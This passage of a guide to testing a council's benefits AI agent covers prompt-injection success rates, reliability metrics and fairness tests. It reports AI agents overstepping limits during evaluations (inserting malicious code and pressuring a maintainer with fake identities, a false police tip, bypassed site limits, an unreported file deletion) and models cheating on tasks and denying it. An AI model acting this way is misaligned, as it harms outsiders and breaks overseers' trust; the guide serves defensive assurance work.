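The paper found only a weak tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better, with too many exceptions to help much in choosing a model. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly more robust.

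Developers have since released several generations of models, so these percentages don't predict results for an agent built in late 2026. But the method of attack has not changed, and agents still mix instructions and data, which makes the attack possible. NVIDIA's findings suggest that attackers still often get in through the software around the model. The council should assume its own agent is susceptible to injection and measure how often attacks succeed.

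### What a success rate means when attackers can try again

Testers have to define an attempt and a success before they calculate anything. For the benefits agent, an attempt is one uploaded letter, and a success is a false change in the case system, which the tester confirms by checking the record. If a program judges the results instead, its errors can badly distort a low success rate. With 10 real successes in 500 letters, a program that wrongly counts 1% of the failures as successes adds about 5 false ones, so about a third of the recorded successes would be false. The competition's organisers used automated judges, with human experts for disputed cases, and applied a stricter judge before selecting attacks for their later tests.

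Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. If attempts are independent, the chance that *k* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Ten successes in 500 hostile letters give a success rate of *p* = 0.02 per letter. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, over 50 letters and more than 95% over 149. An agent that handles 20,000 conversations a month could receive 149 hostile letters without anyone noticing the extra volume.

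The 2% is an estimate based on 10 successes in 500 attempts. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%, which puts the chance of at least one success over 50 letters between 42% and 84%. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the rate from one test session may not be reproducible, and recommend repeating the whole run.

Real attack attempts are often not independent. Suppose half of the fraudster's letter designs never work and the other half work 4% of the time, so the average is still 2%. If the fraudster picks one design at random and sends it 50 times, the chance that at least one letter works is half of 1 − 0.96^50, or about 44%. In the extreme case, one design in 50 always works and the others never do. Repeating a randomly chosen design then has a 2% chance of success, while trying all 50 designs is certain to succeed.

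When the US AI Safety Institute repeated its attacks 25 times, the average success rate across five malicious goals rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had been independent with the same 57% chance of success, the formula would have given almost 100%. Some combinations of task and attack evidently kept failing however often the testers repeated them. The competition's attacks came much closer to the formula, which gives 89% after ten queries for a single-query rate of 20%. This is probably because the attacks were varied, with an average of about 107 per behaviour in the collection.

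An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because *p* rises as they learn. The council can lower the chance by limiting uploads or by investigating the first suspicious letter, but only if it detects the failed attempts. The formula therefore gives only a rough estimate, and the true chance may be higher or lower. A better measure is to give several testers 50 attempts each at the same goal, let them adapt, and report how many reached it.

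### Keeping the test from harming outsiders

Security testing involves making a system misbehave, which can affect people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs.

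Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

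The agents had not escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access to download tools. It had not told them to stay away from real people. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, but other runs went wrong even with the correct instructions. The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour. With dedicated live monitoring, it could have stopped them sooner.

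A belief that the targets were simulated does not seem to fully explain the agent's attacks. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulated versions of the test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The investigators recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

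A mistaken belief that the environment is sealed can be just as dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The testers had told the models there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, which occurred in January 2026 and was not discovered until August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

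Less dramatic tests can also affect people outside the test. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a false tip through the police form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them.

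That case was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

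The council can avoid most of this by testing on a copy. The copy contains fictional residents, its mail server stores messages instead of sending them, and its only outside connection is to the model's provider. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside testers that suit this arrangement: they should verify the isolation before every evaluation, keep access keys outside the environment, and confirm that each task has a legitimate solution, because agents facing an impossible task look for workarounds. A monitor configured with the test's scope should watch the agent's actions and end any run that exceeds that scope.

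Under the same rules, testers should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"). A false statement of fact can do harm because an agent that was told it has no internet access, but finds a working connection, may conclude that anything it reaches through that connection is part of the simulation.

Instructions are still the weakest safeguard. The Australian guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in protections. It recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, issuing credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. The guidance is for organisations that test cyber capabilities, often with safeguards reduced. Uploading hostile payslips to the council's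 benefits agent is a milder test. But if the council's testers use their own AI agent to invent attacks, the guidance applies directly to that agent, which may need tighter containment than the benefits agent.

A copy can differ from the live service, most often in its permissions, so the council should also check the live permissions by hand, using test accounts and no attacking agent.

### What the security report should contain

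A security report is usable if a reader who was not present for the testing can tell which attackers the results apply to. For the benefits agent, the main entries might look like this.

| Item | Entry for the hidden-instruction tests |
|---|---|
| System tested | Full agent on an isolated copy, with model version, instructions, tools and permissions listed |
| Attacker access | Uploaded letters only; testers saw every result and, in round two, knew how the confirmation button worked |
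| Effort | Three testers for ten days; 1,000 letters in English, Somali and Polish |
| Findings | Round one: 10 false changes in 500 letters. Round two: 4 in 500 |
| Fixes | Confirmation button added after round one; summary now generated by the filing tool |
| Retests | Button retested in round two and bypassed; new summary not yet retested |

The report should state what access the testers had and how much effort they made, because these matter as much as the findings. Four successful attacks by testers who could see every result indicate a different danger from four by someone who couldn't, and a success rate from an afternoon of testing is weak evidence of what criminals could do in a month. The report should also list the attacks the team did not try. Here those include poisoned memory and compromised components, so the council can't cite these results as evidence about either.

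Each finding needs enough detail for the council's engineers to reproduce it, including each step the agent took and the resulting state of the case system. The working attacks belong in a restricted annex, because other agents built on the same model may be vulnerable to them. If the model or a supplier's component caused the problem, the report should record when the council told the supplier and what the supplier did in response.

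A fix is unconfirmed until someone has tested it by attacking the changed system. The new summary in the table has not been tested this way, so the finding stays open and the last measured rate still applies. That rate is 4 successes in 500 letters. Under the formula, a fraudster who makes 50 independent attempts at that rate has about a 33% chance of getting at least one false change through.

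## Reliability assurance: does the agent do its job dependably?

Reliability assurance measures what share of residents' ordinary requests the agent handles correctly, and whether it handles the same request correctly every time. The tests don't involve an attacker, but an agent can fail badly without one.

In 2024, New York City's chatbot for business owners told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, and told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which city law forbids. Journalists got these answers by asking plain questions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) lists the chatbot among systems that looked capable in internal assessments and then failed in use. Deployers may also have to pay for wrong answers. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement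 fares.

### Defining failure

According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The council's operational design domain already describes the conditions. The council could claim that the agent files the correct change, or rightly passes the case to an officer, in at least 97% of conversations within that domain.

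Pan and colleagues count a handover as a success if the agent recognises that it lacks what it needs and passes the case to a person instead of inventing an answer. With no other condition, an agent that passed every resident to an officer would score 100%. Officers should therefore mark in advance which test tasks need a person, and testers should count any other handover as a failure unless the resident asked for one. Residents may well ask, and *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that New York City wants to make companies with automated customer service offer the option of speaking to a person.

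The definition also has to cover how the agent reached its result. Suppose the agent copies last year's rent into a claim without opening the new tenancy agreement, and the rent hasn't changed. The record is correct, but the agent has failed, because the same shortcut will produce a wrong payment when a tenant's rent has changed.

### Choosing the tasks

The council should draw its test tasks from the work the agent will get. Before launch, these can come from telephone logs, emails and old claim files, with invented people in place of the real ones. A random sample of 400 keeps the mix close to real demand. Rare but serious cases, such as weekly payslips that look monthly, need a separate set, because 400 random tasks may include none of them. The council should report that set's results separately, since adding it to the sample would distort the overall rate.

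Each task should run from the resident's first message to the final record and the message the resident receives. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues point out in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* that reviewers of failed public systems, including the Dutch benefits scandal and Michigan's MIDAS, often blame too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps before and after it.

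### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues (February 2026, later revised) take their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. They divide it into four dimensions with twelve metrics, all scored from 0 to 1. The tests in the right-hand column come from the council.

| Dimension | Metrics | Test of the benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar cost and time | Run every task five times |
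| Robustness | Success despite faults, changed data formats and reworded requests | Break tools, change date formats, rephrase messages |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | Record the agent's confidence and compare it with the result |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no rule broken; severity when the agent breaks one | Check every action against a list of rules |

They applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of tasks consisted of 165 from the larger GAIA benchmark for general assistants, which involves web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. The other set came from tau-bench, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Each agent attempted every task five times.

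Accuracy rose considerably over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The study covers only these two benchmarks with one harness each, and the same model could produce different results in a different harness. Even so, the findings give reason to doubt that a newer, more accurate model will be proportionately more dependable.

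The study deliberately excludes adversarial attacks. An agent could score 1 on all twelve metrics and still obey a hidden instruction in a payslip.

### Running the same task more than once

Ordinary software tests assume that a repeated test gives the same result. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) lists this among five assumptions that agents break. Lowering a model's temperature setting reduces its randomness, but Rabanser and colleagues found that outcomes still varied when they set it to zero wherever the model allowed. They attribute this to details such as hardware rounding and the load on the provider's servers. Testers therefore have to run each task several times, restoring the copy of the case system to the same state before each run.

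There are two useful ways to summarise the runs. The metric pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, that chance is *p*^*k*. Outcome consistency, from Rabanser and colleagues, measures how far each task is from a coin toss:

*C*_out = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂*_t − 1)²

Here *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂*_t is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task *t*. A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

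Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of runs. One is erratic and has a 90% chance of succeeding each time it tries any task. The other is predictable and always succeeds at the same nine tasks in ten but always fails the tenth.

| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 0.9^8 ≈ 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 | 1 |

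The difference matters to a resident with irregular hours who reports new wages every month. With the erratic agent, the chance of a year without an error is 0.9^12, or about 28%. With the predictable agent, the resident gets either the right result every month or the wrong one every month.

The predictable agent is easier to make safe, because the council can find the task that always fails and send it to an officer. Until it does, everyone who brings that task gets a wrong result. If the task is reporting self-employed income, the errors all fall on self-employed residents, which is a matter for fairness assurance.

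A consistency score means little without the success rate, because an agent that fails every task every time scores a perfect 1. Using a small number of runs also inflates an erratic agent's score, because chance makes some tasks look steadier than they are. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64. Rabanser and colleagues corrected an error in their consistency calculation after an early version of the paper, so a deployer should use figures from the revised version.

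A supplier might instead quote pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. The erratic agent's pass@8 is more than 99.99%. Pass@k is relevant to work such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out the successful attempt. But a resident gets one answer and usually can't tell whether it is right.

Outcome consistency was low for every model in the study, and agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They took similar kinds of actions in each run but varied the order. The order matters if the benefits agent crashes partway through an update, because deleting the old address before saving the new one may leave the claim with neither. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can find more ways to solve a task.

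### Rewording requests and breaking tools

Residents do not phrase things the way a test designer does. One writes "I need to report a reduction in earnings" and another "they cut my hours again". To test this, the council rewrites each request in several ways and compares the success rate with the original one:

*R*_prompt = min(*Acc*_reworded / *Acc*_original, 1)

If the success rate falls from 90% to 81%, the score is 0.9. An agent that succeeds half the time with either wording scores 1, so this ratio, too, should be reported with the success rate.

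Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. The council could do the same, but should add wording from real messages, which are likely to be messier. An officer has to check that each version keeps the original meaning. For example, "I might be starting a job" doesn't mean the same as "I've started a job", so an agent is right to treat them differently.

In fault tests, the council makes the agent's tools fail on purpose. The case system times out, a search returns an error, or a login expires halfway through. Rabanser and colleagues injected such faults with a probability of 20%. They also changed the format of the data that tools returned, such as the order of fields or the date style. A supplier's update could change the format of the benefits agent's data without warning. If the update switched from British to American dates, an agent still expecting British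 dates would read 3 April as 4 March.

Most models in the study coped well with faults and changed formats, but they varied widely in how they handled rewording. This is surprising, since a broken tool seems like the harder problem. The study tested only some of the changes an agent meets in practice. Its fault score also measures only whether the agent completed the task, which is too narrow for a council. If the case system is down all afternoon, the agent should leave the change unfiled and make sure the resident knows. It would be dangerous for the agent to say "I've updated your claim" after a write that timed out, or to file a change again when the first attempt had in fact gone through. The testers should therefore write down the right outcome for each fault and break the connection at every step of a filing, not just at the start.

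### Recording the agent's confidence

The council could let the agent handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to officers. This works only if the agent's confidence predicts its success, so after each task the testers ask it how likely it is to have succeeded and compare its answer with the recorded result.

An agent's confidence ratings should have two properties, calibration and discrimination. Ratings are calibrated if they match actual success rates, so that tasks rated 80% succeed about 80% of the time. They discriminate if successes tend to get higher ratings than failures. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its tasks and rates every one at 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help an officer decide which claims to check.

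A combined score can hide poor discrimination. The Brier score used in the study is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The agent that always answers 90% gets 1 − (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²) = 0.91, a high score even though its ratings never distinguish failures from successes. Rabanser and colleagues use only this score for predictability in their overall figure, so a deployer should ask for discrimination separately. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

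### Checking actions against rules

The final record can't show everything the agent did, so the testers also compare the full log of its actions with the council's rules. An ordinary program can check many of these rules, for example that the resident pressed "confirm" before each change, that the agent opened no record outside the claim, and that it disclosed no address before the identity check. People need to read the log to check the rest, such as whether the agent's explanation misled the resident.

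Rabanser and colleagues score rule-breaking in two parts. Compliance, *S*_comp, is the share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule. For tasks with a violation, they take the worst one and give it a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The harm score, *S*_harm, is 1 minus the average severity over those tasks. The safety score combines them:

*R*_Saf = 1 − (1 − *S*_comp)(1 − *S*_harm)

The score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of a violation. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, always at severity 0.5, scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98. An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, always at severity 1, gets the same score, since 1 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.98.

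Over 20,000 conversations a month, that would mean 800 moderate violations from one agent and 400 severe violations from the other. If a moderate violation is a skipped explanation and a severe one is reading out a neighbour's address to a stranger, no council would regard the agents as equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average because averaging hides rare disasters, and treat a fall in safety as violating a hard constraint. But the safety score is itself an average over severities, so it can also hide rare severe violations. The council needs a separate limit for severe violations and enough test runs to check it.

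Recent models in the study broke far fewer rules on tau-bench than older ones, and severe violations were rare. The most common violations across all models were incorrect charges or refunds, which is a poor sign for an agent that handles wages and rent.

### Agents that cheat without an attacker

Some agents break rules because doing so is the quickest way to finish. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the UK AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, though nobody had prompted them to. The institute counted an action as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. It used an AI monitor to search the logs, which may have missed cases, so it treats its rates as minimums. Most of the models did not acknowledge the cheating when asked, so an agent's own assurance that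 it followed the rules is poor evidence.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

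OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 5.5, also at 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Models a few points apart may not really differ, but chance can't explain a gap between 1% and 60%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal notes that it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

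The tracker gives the council a good reason to avoid some models, but it does not predict how often the benefits agent would break rules, because the scenarios, tools and instructions are different. A low cheating rate also does not imply resistance to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates, but Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection, so a council that chose its model by one ranking alone could do badly on the other.

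The council can test for the same behaviour by including tasks with a tempting shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses tasks with naturally arising shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby data. For the benefits agent, one task might include a payslip with an unreadable figure that the agent could guess from last month's. Another might use the resident's hypothetical question about a partner moving in, with no request to file anything. A run fails if the agent takes the shortcut, even if its guess is correct.

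### Faulty answers and lenient judges

Errors in a test can make its results wrong about the agent. Earlier researchers found that 24 of tau-bench's original 50 airline tasks had faults, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was significantly higher on these tasks than on all 50. Calibration was also better, because a faulty answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not reliably change.

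If the expected answers to 20 of the council's 400 tasks were wrong, a perfect agent would score 95%, and an agent that made the same mistakes as the officers would score higher. When every agent fails a task in every run, the task is worth checking for errors. Bugs in the test environment can also distort scores. In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, which it ran with Singapore and other partners, agents hit such bugs on 13% to 40% of the cybersecurity tasks they failed. The bugs may have made the success rates too low, although a more capable agent could have worked around them.

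AI judges, models that read the logs and decide whether the agent behaved acceptably, tend to err in the agent's favour. The same exercise compared two of them with human annotators in nine languages, on tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The judges disagreed with the annotators about 23% and 28% of the time and were more lenient in most languages. The dataset was small, but an error rate that high would far exceed the violation rates a council cares about. If the agent broke a rule in 40 of 2,000 runs and the judge missed a quarter of them, the council would record a violation rate of 1.5% instead of 2%. A judge built on the same model as the agent may be worse, since Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents sharing a model often fail together. Rabanser and colleagues used an AI judge for their own safety scores and list it as a limitation.

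The council should therefore use a program to check every rule that a program can check, and have people read all the runs that the judge flags. People should also read a random sample of the runs it passes, because a lenient judge's mistakes will mostly be among them.

### Why the council needs its own test

No published benchmark seems to fit, though relying on one would be cheaper. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that a benchmark for public-sector agents should link individually meaningful tasks into whole processes, use realistic work, cover tasks specific to the public sector, and report cost and fairness as well as success. They screened more than 1,300 papers and found 518 agent benchmarks. Of these, 308 were realistic, 94 of the realistic ones also tested whole processes, and 8 of those 94 concerned the public sector. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness, and only 1.9% of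 the 518 reported any fairness measure. The eight cover subjects including courts, climate finance and logistics, but not welfare benefits.

The exact counts are uncertain because a language model did most of the sorting. On a sample of 54 papers, its classifications agreed poorly with the researchers' on which benchmarks tested whole processes. It counted more benchmarks than they did as meeting that criterion but fewer as belonging to the public sector, so it may have missed some suitable ones. The general shortage is harder to dispute because so few papers report fairness at all.

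Rystrøm and colleagues advise public bodies to treat anything a benchmark leaves out as a limit on the conclusions its score can support. The council could use published scores to shortlist models, then test the whole agent on its own 400 tasks. Before the agent is run, two benefits officers should independently write the expected result for each task and compare their answers. Where they disagree, the council's rule may be unclear, and the council has to settle it before marking the agent right or wrong.

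## Fairness assurance: does the agent serve different groups equally well?

Suppose 400 of the benefits agent's 20,000 monthly conversations are in Somali. If the agent gets 9% of those wrong and 2.5% of the rest, its overall success rate is 97.4%. That meets the council's 97% reliability target, even though the error rate is more than three times as high for Somali speakers as for other residents.

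In fairness assurance, the council looks for gaps like this. It chooses which groups to compare and which outcome matters, measures that outcome for each group, and works out what causes any gap. It then fixes the gap or justifies it in writing.

### Choosing groups and outcomes

Testers can take the first groups to compare from equality law. Great Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine protected characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework for UK public bodies, recommends checking an AI system's outcomes against this law. The Act also covers indirect discrimination, so a practice that is the same for everyone can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular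 disadvantage and the organisation can't show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An agent that works only for people who write fluent English could fall under this rule.

The council also adds groups of service users whose messages and documents differ from those the agent receives most often. These are Somali and Polish speakers, self-employed residents, and people who have someone else to act for them. Language and type of work are not on the list, although language is closely tied to race, which the Act defines to include nationality and ethnic origin.

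To sort results by group, the council can ask residents about their ethnicity and any disabilities in an optional survey and store the answers where the agent can't read them. Guessing ethnicity from surnames would put some people in the wrong group, and surnames can't be used to identify disabled residents.

Whether a test finds a gap between groups can depend on which outcome it measures. An agent could answer equally accurately in English and Somali but pass 10% of English conversations and 30% of Somali ones to an officer. If officers take a week to reply, Somali speakers get slower help, and comparing only the accuracy of answers would miss this. The council therefore records whether the agent answered correctly, completed the task, wrongly refused a valid request, or referred the resident to staff. It chooses its main outcome before testing, because anyone who tries enough comparisons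 afterwards will find a gap by chance. For the benefits agent, the main outcome is the share of valid requests that fail.

### Comparing real groups

The most direct method is to have people from each group use the agent and compare the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) did this with a retail customer service agent built on GPT-4o. In the United States, they recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands. Each person tried four of 18 tasks, such as changing an order.

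The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for Standard American English (SAE) speakers and 39.4% for African American Vernacular English (AAVE) speakers. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points (52.1% against 33.4%), because success fell with age for AAVE speakers and rose slightly for SAE speakers. A council that tested age and dialect separately would underestimate the problem for older AAVE speakers. That group had only 22 participants, compared with about 40 in each of the others, so the exact gap is uncertain.

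This method captures everything that differs between the groups, including things the testers never thought of, but for the same reason it can't isolate the cause. In this study, dialect coincided with race, so it couldn't separate their effects. The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations and attributed 62% of them to the user alone, citing misunderstandings and partly followed instructions. A council should still count these as service failures, because helping confused residents is part of the agent's job.

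Simulated users are cheaper than real people, but they are a poor substitute in fairness testing. Success rates with simulated users differed from those with real people by an average of 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for African American Vernacular English speakers, whom the agent also served worse.

Another weakness of live records is that different groups bring different tasks. For example, if Polish speakers have irregular wages more often, the agent will make more errors in their cases even if it understands Polish perfectly.

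### Changing a single detail

A paired-change test avoids this by running the same case twice with only one detail changed, such as a name or dialect, and checking whether the outcome changes.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) swapped the person's gender in 617 care records from a London council and had models summarise both versions. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Google's Gemma wrote more about men's physical and mental health and more often played down women's needs, which could affect who gets care if staff rely on the summaries. Both models date from 2024, but a council could repeat the test on whichever model it uses now.

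Testers must compare an agent's actions as well as its words. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) reworded requests to email agents without changing the task. For an agent built on GPT-5.6 Terra, indirect wording lowered success by 22.4 points on one set of tasks and 10.7 on another. Indian English lowered it by 14.7 points on one set and had no clear effect on the other. With indirect and formal wording, the agents' main error was leaving out required actions. In one set, formal wording raised the share of tasks in which the agent used no tools from 0.4% to 12.2%. A resident who writes "my hours have been cut and I don't know what happens now" might therefore get a sympathetic reply and no change to the claim. The dialect results are a deliberate worst case, since software generated the text by applying documented features of each dialect as densely as possible.

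Tests that change only a name have found little difference in how recent models treat different groups. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models hiring, lending and medical triage cases under names associated with six combinations of race and gender. Across 7,909 decisions, only 4 of 34 comparisons showed a consistent difference, all in hiring. In those four, names associated with white men scored lowest, between 1.4 and 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. The models made each decision in a single reply without tools, so the results are weak evidence of how fairly agents treat people in longer tasks.

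An earlier draft of that paper mistakenly reported a substantial disparity, and a council could easily make the same error. Models often score the same case differently when run twice, so the researchers measured this noise as the difference between two identical runs. They then compared it with the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups, which was roughly 2.4 times as large. But even with no bias, the range of six random scores is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, so the draft's ratio was almost entirely due to chance. A council that compares six names should first measure the spread of six identical runs.

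Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, reused some of these cases in 40,726 requests to five models from different companies. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference. They warn against treating this result as a fairness certificate, partly because models recognise such tests. When asked to rank identical applications that differed only in the name, the models declared a tie every time and described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Such a tie gives no information about real applicants, so the researchers also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality.

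They also planted disparities of known size in the data, and their method found the large ones reliably but not the small ones. The council can do the same by altering some of its Polish test results and checking whether the analysis detects the change.

Paired tests miss whatever the tester doesn't change. A name is a weak signal of someone's background, and Morla and colleagues point out that it also suggests social class. Some records can't be paired at all. Rickman had to exclude those that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because swapping the gender would have changed the situation described. The council therefore needs to compare real groups to find gaps, and to use paired tests to help explain them.

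### Why two definitions of fairness conflict

An agent has equal error rates if it makes each kind of mistake equally often in every group. It is calibrated across groups if a given score or warning is right equally often in every group.

Suppose the agent flags claims that it predicts need an officer. The base rate, which is the share of a group's claims that do need one, is 10% for residents with regular wages and 40% for those with irregular wages. In both groups, the agent flags 80% of the claims that need an officer and 10% of those that don't.

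| | Regular wages | Irregular wages |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims that need an officer | 100 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 320 |
| Wrong flags | 90 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80/170 ≈ 47% | 320/380 ≈ 84% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag is much less likely to be correct when the resident has regular wages. For 84% of the flags in that group to be correct, with the agent still catching 80 claims, it could wrongly flag only 15 of the other 900, or 1.7%. Its error rates would then differ between the groups.

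The conflict is general. Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the share of claims needing an officer that the agent flags, and *f* the share of other claims that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If *t* and *f* are the same in both groups but *b* differs, this share must differ too, unless the agent never flags a claim wrongly or never flags one correctly. Similar results hold for scores. Morla and colleagues acknowledge that measuring actions instead of words does not avoid these results.

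Equal error rates matter more for the benefits agent. Most of its tasks have a right answer that the council can check, and residents with valid requests lose out when the agent gets them wrong. A higher base rate can explain why residents with irregular wages see an officer more often, but it can't justify the agent failing more of their valid requests.

Calibration still matters where officers use the agent's confidence to decide what to check. If the agent reports 95% confidence in both languages but is right only 85% of the time in Somali, officers will check too few Somali-language claims.

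### How many cases a comparison needs

One example in Boban's framework has an error rate of 5% for one group and 9% for another. Suppose these are the benefits agent's failure rates for valid requests in English and Somali. The council wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists. The number of cases it needs in each group is

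*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.09 × 0.91) / (0.09 − 0.05)² ≈ 634.

The normal distribution gives 1.96 for the 5% risk and 0.84 for the 80% power. A random sample of 400 conversations, like the one in the reliability test, would contain about eight in Somali. Collecting enough live conversations would take at least seven weeks, and the agent's errors would affect residents in the meantime.

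Smaller groups would take longer to collect enough cases. A group that holds five conversations a month would need more than ten years. With 60 cases in each group, the council could reliably detect only a rise from 5% to roughly 22% or more, so finding "no significant difference" in a test that small is very weak evidence of equal service.

The council can write extra test cases for small groups instead of sampling in proportion to their numbers. It can also pair tests by running each task in both English and Somali, which reduces the number of tasks needed. Suppose 4% of tasks fail in both languages, 1% only in English and 5% only in Somali. The failure rates are again 5% and 9%, but about 290 paired tasks are enough to detect the gap. Running a few tasks many times measures only how the agent handles those tasks, so it can't replace testing more tasks. Combining Somali and Polish speakers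 would increase the sample size but could hide a problem that affects only one group.

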